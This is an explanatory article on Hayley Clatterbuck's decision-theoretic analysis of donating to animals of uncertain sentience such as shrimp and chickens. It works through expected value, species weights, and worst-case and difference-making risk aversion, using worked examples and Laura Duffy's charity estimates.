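# Prioritizing beings of uncertain sentience: Hayley Clatterbuck's decision-theoretic analysis

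## Why does expected value favor huge numbers of animals that may feel nothing?

Donors who want to do as much good as possible sometimes have to choose between species. The same money might fund malaria nets for children, a campaign to get hens out of cages, or equipment that stuns farmed shrimp before slaughter. These projects are hard to compare, partly because nobody knows whether shrimp feel anything. In October 2023 Hayley Clatterbuck published *Prioritizing animals of uncertain sentience*, a report on how to choose in such cases. Clatterbuck was then a philosophy researcher at Rethink Priorities, a think tank that works with foundations and nonprofits.

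The report is part of Rethink Priorities' *The CURVE Sequence*, short for "Causes and Uncertainty: Rethinking Value in Expectation". The series aimed to explore alternatives to expected value maximization, the usual method for comparing causes, and to examine whether people who accept that method must put preventing existential catastrophes above everything else. One companion report replaced the method with contractualism and considered how many moral claims a dollar can meet, with stronger claims counting for more. Clatterbuck's report stays closer to the usual method, since it still treats welfare as what matters but varies the attitude to risk.

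Sentience here means the capacity for conscious experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. An animal's welfare range is how much better or worse off it can be, from its worst state to its best, if it is sentient. To find the expected value (EV) of an action, multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. For an action A that affects a species S, Clatterbuck uses this formula:

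EV(A) = Pr(S is sentient) × V(A if S is sentient) + Pr(S is not sentient) × V(A if S is not sentient)

The formula favors small animals because the animals least likely to be sentient also tend to be the most numerous. By the report's estimates, agriculture kills about 300 million cows, 70 billion chickens, 300 to 620 billion shrimp and more than a trillion insects a year. Even if a shrimp has only a one in ten chance of being sentient, that is about a tenth of the probability for a cow, while the number of shrimp killed is at least a thousand times greater. Clatterbuck calls these numerous animals of doubtful sentience "the many small".

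### A hundred million shrimp against a thousand people

In the main example, Clatterbuck compares two actions of similar cost. One helps 100 million farmed shrimp and raises the value of each life from -0.01 units to 0. The other helps 1,000 people and raises the value of each life from 10 units to 50. The people are certainly sentient, and the probability that shrimp are sentient is 0.1. If the shrimp are sentient and nobody helps them, their lives have a total value of -1,000,000 units. If they are not sentient, the total is zero whether or not anyone helps them.

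| Action | Total value if shrimp are sentient (probability 0.1) | Total value if they are not (probability 0.9) | EV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | -990,000 | 10,000 | -90,000 |
| Help shrimp | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Help humans | -950,000 | 50,000 | -50,000 |

Helping shrimp has an expected value 100,000 units higher than doing nothing, compared with 40,000 units for helping humans, even though there is a 90% chance that the money for shrimp achieves nothing. The shrimp project's expected gain is 1,000,000 units times the probability that shrimp are sentient, so it equals the human project's 40,000 units when that probability is 0.04 and exceeds it when the probability is higher.

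Clatterbuck acknowledges inventing these numbers for illustration, but tried to make them favor humans. A probability of 0.1 is at the low end of what Clatterbuck considers reasonable. Rethink Priorities' own rough estimate for shrimp, which treats them the same as crabs in this respect, has a mean of 0.426 and a 90% interval from 0.2 to 0.7. The bottom of that interval is five times the threshold.

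But large numbers cannot make up for every low probability. The argument works for shrimp because their chance of sentience is low but not tiny. If it were one in a thousand, a shrimp project of the same cost would have to reach 4 billion animals to match the human one. If it were one in a billion, the project would have to reach 4 quadrillion, thousands of times the number of shrimp that farming kills in a year.

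The example also makes the simplifying assumptions that sentience is all or nothing, that every member of a species has it to the same degree, and that the action is certain to work. It counts only welfare, which it adds up across individuals, and it lets one individual's gain make up for another's loss. Clatterbuck expects most of the analysis to hold under more realistic assumptions, but the certainty of success affects the comparison. If the shrimp project had a 40% chance of working and the human project were still certain to work, their expected values would be equal.

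Many moral theories deny that only welfare matters. A strict Kantian, who bases moral value on rationality, will find little value in a shrimp. Contractualists may find extra value in the relations between people. On Martha Nussbaum's capabilities approach, justice requires that every individual reach a certain threshold, and benefits to one species cannot make up for losses to another. Clatterbuck doubts that such theories entirely avoid favoring huge numbers of animals. Someone who values both rationality and happiness, for instance, must still weigh an enormous amount of possible shrimp happiness.

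### Sebo's principle and the rebugnant conclusion

In *The Moral Problem of Other Minds* (2018), the philosopher Jeff Sebo had already compared three principles for treating beings that may or may not be sentient. An incautionary principle permits us to treat such beings as if they felt nothing. A precautionary principle requires us to treat them as sentient. An expected value principle requires us to multiply the probability that they are sentient by the moral value they would have if they were. Sebo found the incautionary principle less plausible than the other two.

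In Clatterbuck's example, anyone who adopts the incautionary permission can assign the shrimp project no value, in which case humans come first. The project is worth the full 1,000,000 units under precaution and 100,000 under the expected value principle, so shrimp come first in both cases. Under the expected value principle, 100 million shrimp with a one in ten chance of sentience also count exactly as much as 10 million shrimp that are certainly sentient. Clatterbuck goes on to question whether a sure benefit to a few and a doubtful benefit to many are interchangeable.

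Clatterbuck calls the conclusion that huge numbers of small animals take priority the "rebugnant conclusion", a name she borrows from Sebo's *The Rebugnant Conclusion* (2023). The name is a pun on Derek Parfit's "repugnant conclusion", which starts with a population of a million very happy people. Suppose that a population of twice as many people, each very slightly less happy, would be better because it contains more happiness. If this step is repeated often enough, the best population is a gigantic one whose members have lives barely worth living. Sebo replaces the barely happy people with ants. If a vast population of ants would contain more total pleasure than a small population of humans, then utilitarians should, other things equal, bring about the ant population.

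Sebo's rebugnant conclusion is about which animals to create, and it does not depend on doubt about whether ants feel. Clatterbuck uses the term more loosely, for spending on animals of doubtful sentience that farms are raising anyway. Sebo has a separate name, "Pascal's bugging", for the case where sheer numbers outweigh a very low chance of sentience. The hard test there is microbes, whose chance of sentience is perhaps less than one in a million. A common response to Pascalian arguments is to ignore extremely small probabilities, but this does not avoid the problem in Clatterbuck's example, because the probability for shrimp is 0.1, which is far higher.

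Sebo accepts both conclusions in theory but expects them to have less effect in practice, because we know far more about how to improve the lives of large animals than of insects, and because what happens to humanity may determine how well all other beings fare in the long run. Sebo considers these reasons plausible but not decisive, since our knowledge of small animals can improve. Other philosophers are less willing to accept the argument's conclusions. In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026) disagree with each other about whether to accept such results or give up the principles behind them.

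### How much can a shrimp feel?

Sebo assumes that animals with small brains can feel less than animals with large ones. If they feel very much less, the argument for shrimp could fail even if shrimp are certainly sentient. *Discussions of (p)sentience of small animals miss the point* (Buhler 2026), a forum post from April 2026, makes this its main complaint. Even supposing that shrimp and insects certainly feel pain, Jim Buhler argues, their feelings might be so faint that enormous numbers of them add up to little. Buhler does not claim that this is so, and thinks that people who prioritize large animals need an argument too. But the argument has to be about welfare ranges, and evidence that shrimp are sentient does not supply it.

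In Clatterbuck's example, each shrimp gains 0.01 units and each person gains 40, so a shrimp already gets only 1/4,000 of what a person gets. At a 0.1 probability of sentience, the ranking flips if the gain per shrimp falls below 0.004, which is 1/10,000 of a person's gain. If shrimp are certain to be sentient, as Buhler supposes, the cut-off falls to 0.0004. EV depends only on the product of the gain per shrimp and the probability that shrimp are sentient, so halving either has the same effect. When a reader asked in 2023 whether EV also depends on welfare range, Clatterbuck agreed and answered that the assumed value per animal already reflects it.

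Buhler's argument about the evidence is stronger. The interval for the probability that shrimp are sentient, 0.2 to 0.7, spans a factor of 3.5, but estimates of how much a small animal can feel may differ by far more. In the discussion under Buhler's post, Vasco Grilo suggested that welfare range, already multiplied by the probability of sentience, might vary with the number of neurons raised to some power between 0 and 2. For an animal with a millionth of a human's neurons, the result could be anywhere from equal to a human's to a trillionth of it. Clatterbuck's 1/4,000 is somewhere in the middle of such a range, and so is the point where the ranking flips.

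Derek Shiller replied to Buhler that the case for small animals does not need evidence of a large welfare range, only a reasonable probability that the range is not too small. That is enough because EV averages over guesses about welfare just as it averages over guesses about sentience. If a sentient shrimp had a one-in-ten chance of gaining more than 0.04 units, a thousandth of a person's gain, and otherwise gained nothing, helping shrimp would still have the higher EV. Shiller also thinks a small brain is mainly a reason to doubt that an animal is sentient at all, and only a weak reason to think its feelings are small.

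Buhler traced the disagreement to where those probabilities come from. Shiller seems to rely on a principle of indifference, which treats possibilities as equally likely when there is no evidence to favor any of them. Philosophers have long disagreed about when this principle is justified. The alternative is to say only that a shrimp's welfare range lies somewhere between zero and a human's, without assigning probabilities within that range. That may describe our knowledge more accurately, but then the EV calculation gives no ranking, because shrimp come out ahead only if their welfare range is near the upper end. Getting an answer from Clatterbuck's formula therefore requires agreeing with Shiller at least enough to put a number in.

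### Extra weight for humans

People who accept all the numbers so far can still put humans first in an EV calculation if they adopt hierarchicalism, the view that equal welfare counts for more in some species than in others. Clatterbuck represents this view with a multiplier for each species. With a weight of 1 for shrimp and 10 for humans, the EV of helping humans rises to 400,000, compared with 100,000 for helping shrimp.

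In the example, humans need far less extra weight than that. The expected gains are 100,000 for shrimp and 40,000 for humans, so helping humans has the higher expected value once the human weight is more than 2.5 times the shrimp weight (a footnote in the report rounds this to "roughly 3x"). If the probability that shrimp are sentient is 0.426, Rethink Priorities' own mean estimate, instead of 0.1, the required ratio rises to about 10.7, and a tenfold weight is no longer enough.

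That sensitivity seems to strengthen Clatterbuck's first objection to hierarchicalism, which is that the weights are arbitrary. If humans matter more than shrimp, nothing obvious settles whether they matter twice as much or a hundred times as much. People can therefore pick whichever weight gives the verdict they started with, and pick a bigger one when the evidence for shrimp sentience improves.

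The other objection is that the view looks like bias. If pain is bad because of how it feels, two identical pains should be equally bad whoever has them. Many people would give more weight to a dog's experiences than to a pig's, and Clatterbuck sees little reason for that besides favoritism towards a species.

An anonymous commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum thought the bias objection was too hasty, because it works best if experiences add value to the world directly. Experiences might instead matter because they make a creature's life go better, in which case the creature's nature could affect how much they matter. The same ecstatic bliss might add more to a human's well-being than to a shrimp's. Or it might benefit both equally, but a unit of well-being might count for more in a human life.

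In the reply, Clatterbuck conceded that the report had presented "a fairly naive hierarchicalism", on which welfare matters more just because a human has it, and took seriously the idea that the same experience can affect different creatures differently. People who suffer can despair when they reflect on it, feel pain again when they remember it, and lose hope for the future. But despair and painful memories are further experiences, so they are a reason to think that humans suffer more in total. That difference belongs in the value per individual and needs no species weight.

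The suggestion that equal well-being counts for more in some creatures than in others is hierarchicalism in the strict sense, and Clatterbuck left open whether the charge of bias defeats it. The commenter did show how a creature's nature could matter, but nobody in the exchange said which features should raise its weight, or by how much, so the objection that the numbers are arbitrary remains unanswered. Clatterbuck instead proposes counting everyone's welfare equally and allowing some aversion to risk, which can also change the ranking. Clatterbuck acknowledges in a footnote that critics may call risk weights just as unconstrained as species weights, but leaves the defense of risk weights for elsewhere.

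## How do two kinds of risk aversion change the ranking?

Being risk averse usually means accepting a lower average payoff in return for more safety, but it isn't obvious whether helping 1,000 people or 100 million shrimp is the safer choice. Helping the people is certain to do some good, but it leaves open the possibility that the shrimp are suffering. Helping the shrimp removes that possibility, but will probably achieve nothing. Clatterbuck separates two kinds of risk aversion that rank these options differently. Worst-case risk aversion gives extra weight to the worst total states of the world, which favors helping the shrimp. Difference-making risk aversion gives extra weight to cases where one's own action achieves nothing or does harm, which favors helping the people.

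### Extra weight for the worst outcomes

Suppose a fair coin pays you $200 if it lands heads and costs you $100 if it lands tails. The bet has an expected value of $50, but many people would refuse it. Clatterbuck stipulates that every dollar matters equally to you, which rules out an explanation economists often give, that each extra dollar is worth less than the one before. You might still refuse because you care more about what happens if you lose than if you win.

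Lara Buchak, in *Risk and Tradeoffs* (2014), sets out a theory that allows for this. She starts with an unusual way of calculating ordinary expected value. She orders the outcomes from worst to best and begins with the value of the worst, since you are sure to get at least that much. She then adds each improvement over the previous outcome, multiplied by the probability of doing at least that well. With the coin, you are certain of at least -$100 and have a 0.5 chance of $300 more, so the bet is worth -100 + 0.5 × 300 = 50, as before.

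To allow for different attitudes to risk, Buchak passes each probability through a risk function, r, before multiplying. Economists had worked with similar weightings since the 1980s. Buchak's version applies the function to a person's own degrees of belief, which keeps beliefs separate from attitudes to risk. The usual example is squaring, r(p) = p². The coin bet is then worth -100 + 0.25 × 300 = -25, which is worse than refusing. For outcomes x₁ to xₙ, ordered from worst to best, the risk-weighted expected value (REV) is:

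REV = x₁ + r(Pr(at least x₂)) × (x₂ - x₁) + … + r(Pr(at least xₙ)) × (xₙ - xₙ₋₁)

One of Buchak's gambles has three outcomes: $1 with probability 1/2, $2 with probability 1/4 and $4 with probability 1/4. You are sure of $1, with a 1/2 chance of at least $1 more and a 1/4 chance of another $2. The expected value is 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = $2. Squaring those chances reduces it to 1 + 0.25 + 0.125, or about $1.38.

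The theory puts few limits on r, which must leave 0 and 1 unchanged and never fall as the probability rises. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected value. If r gives no weight to anything short of certainty, the result is the maximin rule, which picks the option with the best worst case. For Buchak, the risk function describes how far a person will accept a risk of something worse for a chance of something better. It is neither a belief nor a desire, so someone who squares the 0.5 can still believe that the coin is fair. Buchak thinks that rational people can have different risk functions.

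One reason to want such a theory is a pair of choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Most also prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. If getting nothing has a value of zero, the first preference implies that 10% of the value of $5 million exceeds 11% of the value of $1 million, and the second implies the reverse. The two choices therefore can't both maximize expected value, however the money is valued. A risk function can allow both, because it can treat a drop from 100% to 99% in the chance of winning something as worse than a drop from 11% to 10%. The fact that most people choose this way doesn't prove that they are right to.

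Clatterbuck applies the squared version to shrimp and humans. There are two states of the world, and the better one, in which shrimp feel nothing, has a probability of 0.9:

- Do nothing: -990,000 + 0.9² × 1,000,000 = -180,000
- Help humans: -950,000 + 0.9² × 1,000,000 = -140,000
- Help shrimp: 10,000 in both states, so 10,000

Helping shrimp keeps its expected value because, once shrimp are helped, the total is the same whether or not they are sentient. The other options lose 90,000 units each, so the lead of shrimp over humans grows from 60,000 units to 150,000. Since 0.9² is 0.81, the remaining 0.19 of the weight goes to the state in which shrimp suffer. A donor who gives shrimp a 0.1 chance of sentience therefore chooses as an expected value maximizer would at 0.19. The probability of sentience at which helping shrimp and helping humans tie drops from 0.04 to about 0.02.

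### Extra weight for making no difference

Clatterbuck illustrates the opposite worry with an imagined philanthropist, Jane, who moves millions of dollars from fighting child malnutrition to improving the welfare of farmed insects, which she thinks have a 1% chance of being sentient. One might object that this is a wildly risky use of the money, since it almost certainly does nothing.

Clatterbuck models the protest by applying Buchak's method to the difference an action makes. For each state of the world, she subtracts the total value if you do nothing from the total value if you act. She then orders these differences from lowest to highest and weights the improvements as before to get the difference-making risk-weighted value (DMRAEV). Helping shrimp makes no difference with probability 0.9 and a difference of 1,000,000 units with probability 0.1, so its score is 0 + 0.1² × 1,000,000 =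 10,000. Helping humans adds 40,000 units in either state, so it scores 40,000 and now ranks first.

Expected value ranks helping 100 million shrimp with a one in ten chance of sentience equally with helping 10 million shrimp that are certainly sentient. Worst-case risk aversion favors helping the 100 million, while difference-making risk aversion favors helping the 10 million. Helping the 10 million is worth 100,000 units under each of these methods. Helping the 100 million is worth 190,000 units more than doing nothing under worst-case risk aversion, but only 10,000 more under difference-making risk aversion.

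The two kinds of risk aversion don't always conflict. In *Risk Aversion in Wild Animal Welfare*, McAuliffe (2023) compares two ways of helping 100 insects that would otherwise die painfully from a pesticide, which does 20 units of harm to each. A gentler pesticide would halve that harm, a certain gain of 1,000 units. Ending pesticide use would make the deaths painless but double the population. If the insects' lives before death are neutral, which has a probability of 0.8, this gains 2,000 units. If their lives are bad, at -50 units each, it does 3,000 units of harm. The two options have the same expected value, but both kinds of risk aversion favor the gentler pesticide.

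McAuliffe gives two wrong figures for ending pesticide use. With squared probabilities, its REV is -3,600, not -10,000, and its DMRAEV is 200, not -1,720. Ending pesticide use is therefore 200 units better than the status quo on both scores, far less than the gentler pesticide's 1,000. The two scores agree because the harm would fall in the state that is already worse. They diverge for the shrimp project because all its good falls in the worse state. Giving that state more weight helps the project, while giving the likely failure more weight hurts it.

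### What if shrimp are likelier to be sentient?

The DMRAEV of helping shrimp is 1,000,000 times the square of the probability that shrimp are sentient. At a probability of 0.2, the bottom of Rethink Priorities' 90% interval, it equals the human project's 40,000. Clatterbuck acknowledges in a footnote that Rethink Priorities' mean estimate is higher, at 0.426. At that probability, the shrimp project scores about 181,000, more than four times as much as the human project.

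Clatterbuck chose assumptions that favor the human project, so that a ranking with shrimp first would be convincing. Shrimp do rank first under expected value and worst-case risk aversion. But the report concludes that difference-making risk aversion favors humans over shrimp. In that case, assuming a low probability of shrimp sentience is no longer cautious, because the assumption produces the result.

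A donor who accepts a probability of 0.426 can still put humans first by being more risk averse. If we replace the square with p^k, k = 1 is risk neutral and higher values of k mean more aversion. Humans come first once k exceeds about 1.4 at a probability of 0.1, or about 3.8 at 0.426.

Laura Duffy's companion study for Rethink Priorities, *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* (2023), offers a way to judge whether 3.8 is a lot. You must either save 10 people for certain or take a gamble that might save 1,000. An expected value maximizer gambles once the chance of success exceeds 1%. Duffy treats someone who wants at least a 5% chance as moderately risk averse. The table shows the minimum chance of success required at each power of p and the resulting score for shrimp. Helping humans always scores 40,000.

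| k | Chance needed to gamble on saving 1,000 | Shrimp score at probability 0.1 | Shrimp score at probability 0.426 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 100,000 | 426,000 |
| 1.5 | 4.6% | 31,600 | 278,000 |
| 2 | 10% | 10,000 | 181,000 |
| 3 | 22% | 1,000 | 77,300 |
| 4 | 32% | 100 | 32,900 |

At a probability of 0.1, Duffy's moderate level of risk aversion is enough to put humans first. At 0.426, a donor would put humans first only if they would turn down a one in four chance of saving 1,000 people to be sure of saving 10. Some people may be that risk averse, but Clatterbuck's example uses a much weaker level of risk aversion.

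### Adding chickens

Shrimp are an extreme case because they are so numerous, and humans are because they are certainly sentient. Clatterbuck thinks expected value will be highest for animals in between, which are both numerous and probably sentient. Industrial farming has created huge populations of such animals.

The third project in the comparison helps 1 million chickens and raises the value of each life from -1 to 1. Chickens have a 0.9 probability of being sentient, and Clatterbuck assumes that if shrimp are sentient, chickens are too. That leaves three possible states of the world, with these total values:

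| Action | All three sentient (0.1) | Humans and chickens only (0.8) | Humans only (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | -1,990,000 | -990,000 | 10,000 |
| Help shrimp | -990,000 | -990,000 | 10,000 |
| Help chickens | 10,000 | 1,010,000 | 10,000 |
| Help humans | -1,950,000 | -950,000 | 50,000 |

With squared probabilities, the scores are:

| Action | EV | REV | Expected difference made | DMRAEV |
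|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | -990,000 | -1,170,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Help shrimp | -890,000 | -980,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Help chickens | 810,000 | 650,000 | 1,800,000 | 1,620,000 |
| Help humans | -950,000 | -1,130,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |

Two of these figures are corrections of Clatterbuck's. The report gives the REV of doing nothing as -1,279,900, but the formula gives -1,990,000 + 0.81 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = -1,170,000. A quick check is that the REV of helping humans must be exactly 40,000 higher than that of doing nothing, because helping humans adds 40,000 units in every state. The report also gives the DMRAEV of helping chickens as 810,000, but the chickens gain 2,000,000 units if they are sentient, so it should be 0.81 × 2,000,000 = 1,620,000. The report's figure would be right if each chicken gained one unit instead of two. Neither correction changes the ranking.

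Chickens come first in every column. For total value, this doesn't depend on squaring, because helping chickens stochastically dominates both rival projects. It is at least as likely as either to reach any given level of total value, and more likely to reach some levels. Under Buchak's theory, a dominated option never ranks higher, whichever risk function one uses. For the difference made, helping chickens also dominates helping shrimp, but it doesn't dominate helping humans, because there is a 10% chance that it achieves nothing. Still, k would have to exceed about 37 before humans came first. In Duffy's test, someone with that k would refuse to gamble on saving 1,000 people unless the chance of success was at least about 88%.

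So the result is very robust to risk attitudes, but the stakes are invented. Each chicken gains 2 units, 200 times as much as a shrimp and a twentieth as much as a person. On the difference-making score, chickens would stay ahead of humans until their gain fell to about a fortieth of that. This leaves a good deal of room for error, though someone who thinks chickens feel very little could put their gain below that threshold.

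### Estimates for real projects

Duffy replaced the invented stakes with estimates for actual and possible charity projects, including malaria prevention by the Against Malaria Foundation, campaigns to get companies to stop using eggs from caged hens, and equipment for stunning shrimp at slaughter. Duffy also added a hypothetical project to reduce harmful ammonia in shrimp farm water. Duffy expressed the estimates in disability-adjusted life years, a measure of healthy life lost to illness or early death, and converted those for animals into human equivalents.

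The study used a mean probability of sentience of about 0.9 for hens and 0.4 for shrimp. It expressed their welfare ranges relative to a human's as wide distributions, with 90% intervals of 0.02 to 1 for hens and 0.01 to 2 for shrimp. Both distributions have a median of about 0.14, but the shrimp distribution has a higher mean (0.44 compared with 0.29) because its wider spread includes a few very high values that pull up the average. These inputs give shrimp far more weight than they have in Clatterbuck's example, where each shrimp gains 1/4,000 of what a person gains.

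Duffy's worst-case model used Buchak's theory and ranked eight states of the world that differed in whether hens are suffering, whether shrimp are suffering, and whether an existential catastrophe destroys the value of the future. One difference-making model used the method Duffy and Clatterbuck developed together. Another used weighted-linear utility, a theory that Bottomley and Williamson published in 2023 and Clatterbuck's report leaves for future work. Further models added an aversion to poorly known probabilities.

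Weighted-linear utility bases risk weights on the values of outcomes, whereas Buchak's theory bases them on rank. The weighted-linear rule multiplies each outcome's probability by a weight that shrinks as the outcome gets better, rescales the results to add up to one, and uses them to average the outcomes' values. A disaster therefore counts for more than a mild disappointment, even if each is the worst outcome of its gamble. In Clatterbuck's example, where the outcomes are the differences an action makes and shrimp have a 0.1 probability of sentience, this rule puts humans first if a gain of 1,000,000 units gets less than three-eighths of the weight of no gain. If the probability is 0.426, the gain must get less than about one-eighteenth of that weight. So here, too, when sentience is more probable, it takes much stronger risk aversion to put humans first.

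The following table shows the value per dollar of each animal project relative to malaria prevention, at Duffy's moderate levels of risk aversion. A figure of 2 means twice as much value as malaria prevention. The figures are approximate because Duffy gives most results as rounded powers of ten.

| Project | EV | Worst-case risk aversion | Difference-making, Buchak-style | Difference-making, weighted-linear |
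|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cage-free campaigns | 60 | 60 | 40 | 30 |
| Shrimp, ammonia | 80 | 25 | 8 | 13 |
| Shrimp, stunning | 2 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Malaria prevention averts the loss of about 19 healthy years per $1,000, shrimp stunning 38, and the ammonia project about 1,500. The figure for shrimp stunning was 30 until Duffy corrected an error in November 2023.

Shrimp stunning does about twice as much good as malaria prevention in expectation but falls behind under moderate difference-making risk aversion, as Clatterbuck's example predicts. The ammonia project has a large enough lead to stay ahead under the same aversion, though by less. That lead is speculative, because Duffy did not know what such a project would cost or how likely it was to succeed, and borrowed those figures from stunning.

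The worst-case column is an exception to Clatterbuck's claim that the made-up numbers and Duffy's estimates support the same general conclusions. Worst-case risk aversion strengthens the case for shrimp in Clatterbuck's example, but in Duffy's results it weakens the case for both shrimp projects relative to malaria prevention, and the ammonia project's advantage drops from about 80 times to 25. Duffy writes that the extra weight on possible shrimp suffering only partly offsets the uncertainty about what shrimp can feel.

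The case for hens holds up better under risk aversion. Cage-free campaigns rank slightly behind the ammonia project in expected value but ahead of it in every risk-averse column of the table. They beat malaria prevention by more than a factor of ten in almost every version of Duffy's models. The exception is the highest level of aversion Duffy tested with weighted-linear utility, where a small chance of serious harm outweighs the good the campaigns do in the vast majority of simulations. If hens have a much lower welfare range, between 0.01 and 0.04 of a human's, Duffy expects cage-free campaigns to remain ahead of malaria prevention, but by less than a factor of ten.

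## Is it reasonable to care whether your own action makes a difference?

Clatterbuck models two kinds of risk aversion, and only the difference-making kind ranks the 1,000 people above the 100 million shrimp. A donor who relies on that ranking needs a reason to care about what an action changes, not just how good the world ends up.

Jane, the philanthropist who moves her giving from child malnutrition to insect farms, shows the appeal of this attitude. If the insects have a 1% chance of being sentient, her switch raises expected value only when sentient insects would gain more than 100 times as much as the children lose. Squaring the probability raises that threshold to 10,000 times.

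Clatterbuck suggests thinking of 1,000 possible futures. Jane's gift improves about 10 of them and leaves the other 990 unchanged. An expected value maximizer is satisfied if those 10 improve enough. Someone averse to making no difference thinks the number of improved futures matters in itself, and will accept a lower chance of a great future for a higher chance of improving the future at all.

*On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) argues that wanting to make a difference conflicts with benevolence when it is combined with risk aversion. The paper defines a purely benevolent person as someone who prefers one option to another exactly when the first is better. Maximizing the expected difference you make doesn't conflict with benevolence, because it always leads to the same choice as maximizing expected total value.

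### A surer difference in a worse world

In their main example, a fair coin determines how good the world will be. You can do nothing or choose one of two bets, where x is some positive number:

| Option | Total value, heads | Total value, tails | Difference made, heads | Difference made, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 20 + x | 0 | 20 + x |

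Both bets give you a 0.5 chance of a world worth 10. Each also gives you a 0.5 chance of a better world, worth 20 under A and 20 + x under B, where x is positive. B therefore stochastically dominates A, and it is hard to see why anyone who cared only about the state of the world would choose A. But A is certain to add 10 units, while B adds nothing if the coin lands heads. A difference-making risk-averse agent who squares probabilities scores A at 10 and B at 5 + 0.25x, and so chooses A whenever x is below 20. When x is just below 20, B's expected total is almost 25, compared with 15 for A.

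The problem also arises if we replace Buchak's model of risk with the standard economic one, which leaves the probabilities unchanged and makes each extra unit of difference count for less, for example by taking square roots. Greaves and colleagues use this method and calculate that an agent who takes square roots chooses A if x is below 2.5, but the correct limit is again 20. Squaring the probability and taking the square root of the gain always produce the same ranking when each option achieves either one fixed gain or nothing, so both methods put humans above shrimp in Clatterbuck's example.

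Greaves and colleagues also describe two donors, Rio and Renzo, who have the same aversion. Each can fund a safe project, which saves two lives but does a small amount of harm, or a risky one, which has an equal chance of saving four lives or none. The two risky projects are linked so that exactly one will succeed. Suppose the harm is as bad as losing half a life. With squared probabilities, the safe project scores 1.5 and the risky one scores 1, so both donors choose the safe project and together do as much good as saving three lives. If both had chosen the risky project, they would certainly have saved four.

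Talking it over wouldn't help the two donors, because each counts only what their own project adds, and that doesn't depend on what the other does. Greaves and colleagues contrast this with two friends who miss each other at lunch because each guesses wrongly where the other is going. The donors end up with a worse result even though they know everything relevant. The paper calls this collective defeat and considers it a second sign that the preferences aren't benevolent, though it concedes that this argument isn't conclusive.

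### Whose difference is it?

Greaves and colleagues suspect that people with these preferences want their own lives to be meaningful. In one of their examples, Jacinta sees a drowning child and jumps in before Abdullah, a better rescuer, can get there. In another, Jon hopes a landslide is severe because he could then save six people instead of two, even though 14 others would die instead of one. Many people who want to make a difference are trying to be benevolent, and it would be odd for them to find meaning in preferences that work against that aim. Greaves and colleagues don't claim that benevolence is all that matters morally.

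Clatterbuck's first reply is that the attitude need not be about oneself. You can object to what Jane does with her money even though her choice has no bearing on whether your own life is meaningful. You might also think it tragic if humanity spent all its resources on shrimp that turned out to feel nothing. This is a good answer to the charge of self-absorption, but it doesn't remove the problem with the coin bets, because someone who applies the same scoring to a stranger's choice will want the stranger to choose A.

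Applying the attitude to groups helps with collective defeat. If Rio and Renzo care about the difference they make together, they will both take the risk. Greaves and colleagues accept this, but ask why the group should stop at two people, and suspect that widening it leads back to ordinary benevolence. Pooling helps less with donations for shrimp. Rio's project succeeds when Renzo's fails, but if shrimp aren't sentient, all the donations achieve nothing, however many donors there are.

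In July 2024 Clatterbuck gave a fuller defense. That December, the journal *Ethics* published Clatterbuck and Fischer's *Navigating Uncertainty about Sentience* (2024).

One part of the 2024 defense treats difference-making as a practical rule for people who ultimately care about the total. You can estimate what a donation will add, but you have little idea how much value the world will contain afterwards. Similarly, parents may do more good overall by looking after their own children than by trying to care equally for every child, because they know what their own children need.

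Clatterbuck guesses that difference-making risk aversion probably doesn't always promote the overall good, and perhaps not very often. How much risk you should take can depend on the part of the total that your action doesn't affect, which this rule ignores. Suppose you need $1,000 by tomorrow to pay off a violent bookmaker. If you have $950, you should look for a safe way to make $50. If you have $100, a long shot may be your best chance. A rule based only on what each bet adds would treat both situations the same.

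The other part of the defense is that making a difference might be valuable in itself. We judge a drunk driver who kills a child more harshly than one who gets home safely by luck, even if both took the same risk. Perhaps good actions are similar, and someone who helps deserves more credit than someone who only might have helped. If causing something good matters morally, it makes sense to avoid actions that will probably make no difference.

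A reader objected with an example of MacAskill's, in which someone pushes a paramedic aside to save a life themselves, but less competently. Clatterbuck called this a very difficult objection to the view that being an actual cause is always valuable. She suggested two ways to amend the view. It might matter only that somebody makes the difference, no matter who, or people might deserve credit only if they don't make the good outcome less likely. The objection doesn't affect the difference-making score itself, which is negative in this case because pushing the paramedic aside is worse than doing nothing.

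Finally, Clatterbuck suggests that improvement has value of its own. Two lives could contain the same total happiness, but one starts in depression and ends in joy and friendship, while the other goes the opposite way. Many people think the first life is better. If the same is true of the world, even a purely benevolent person should care about change as well as total happiness.

But this seems to support a different attitude, because the two lives differ in how they change over time, while the difference-making score compares what happens with what would otherwise have happened. A world can improve without your help, and you can make a large difference by slowing its decline. Clatterbuck presents all these arguments as starting points, not proof. The one about actual causes seems closest to explaining the objection to Jane.

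### Is helping humans a dominated choice?

Even if difference-making risk aversion sometimes leads to dominated choices, it might not when choosing between humans and shrimp. Helping humans has a 0.9 chance of bringing the total to 50,000, while helping shrimp has no chance of doing so. But only helping shrimp is certain to bring the total to 10,000, so neither option dominates the other. This holds at any probability of shrimp sentience between 0 and 1.

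One could therefore choose the option with the best difference-making score unless that option is dominated. Clatterbuck considers this kind of safeguard and thinks helping humans over shrimp would probably satisfy it.

These totals, however, leave out the value in the rest of the world. In 2020 the philosopher Christian Tarsney showed that when we are very uncertain about this background value, the option with the higher expected value will often stochastically dominate, even if it wouldn't dominate at any known background value. Suppose our uncertainty follows a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and fatter tails than a normal distribution, and that the average distance from the peak is a million units. If the background value doesn't depend on whether shrimp are sentient, helping shrimp now stochastically dominates helping humans.

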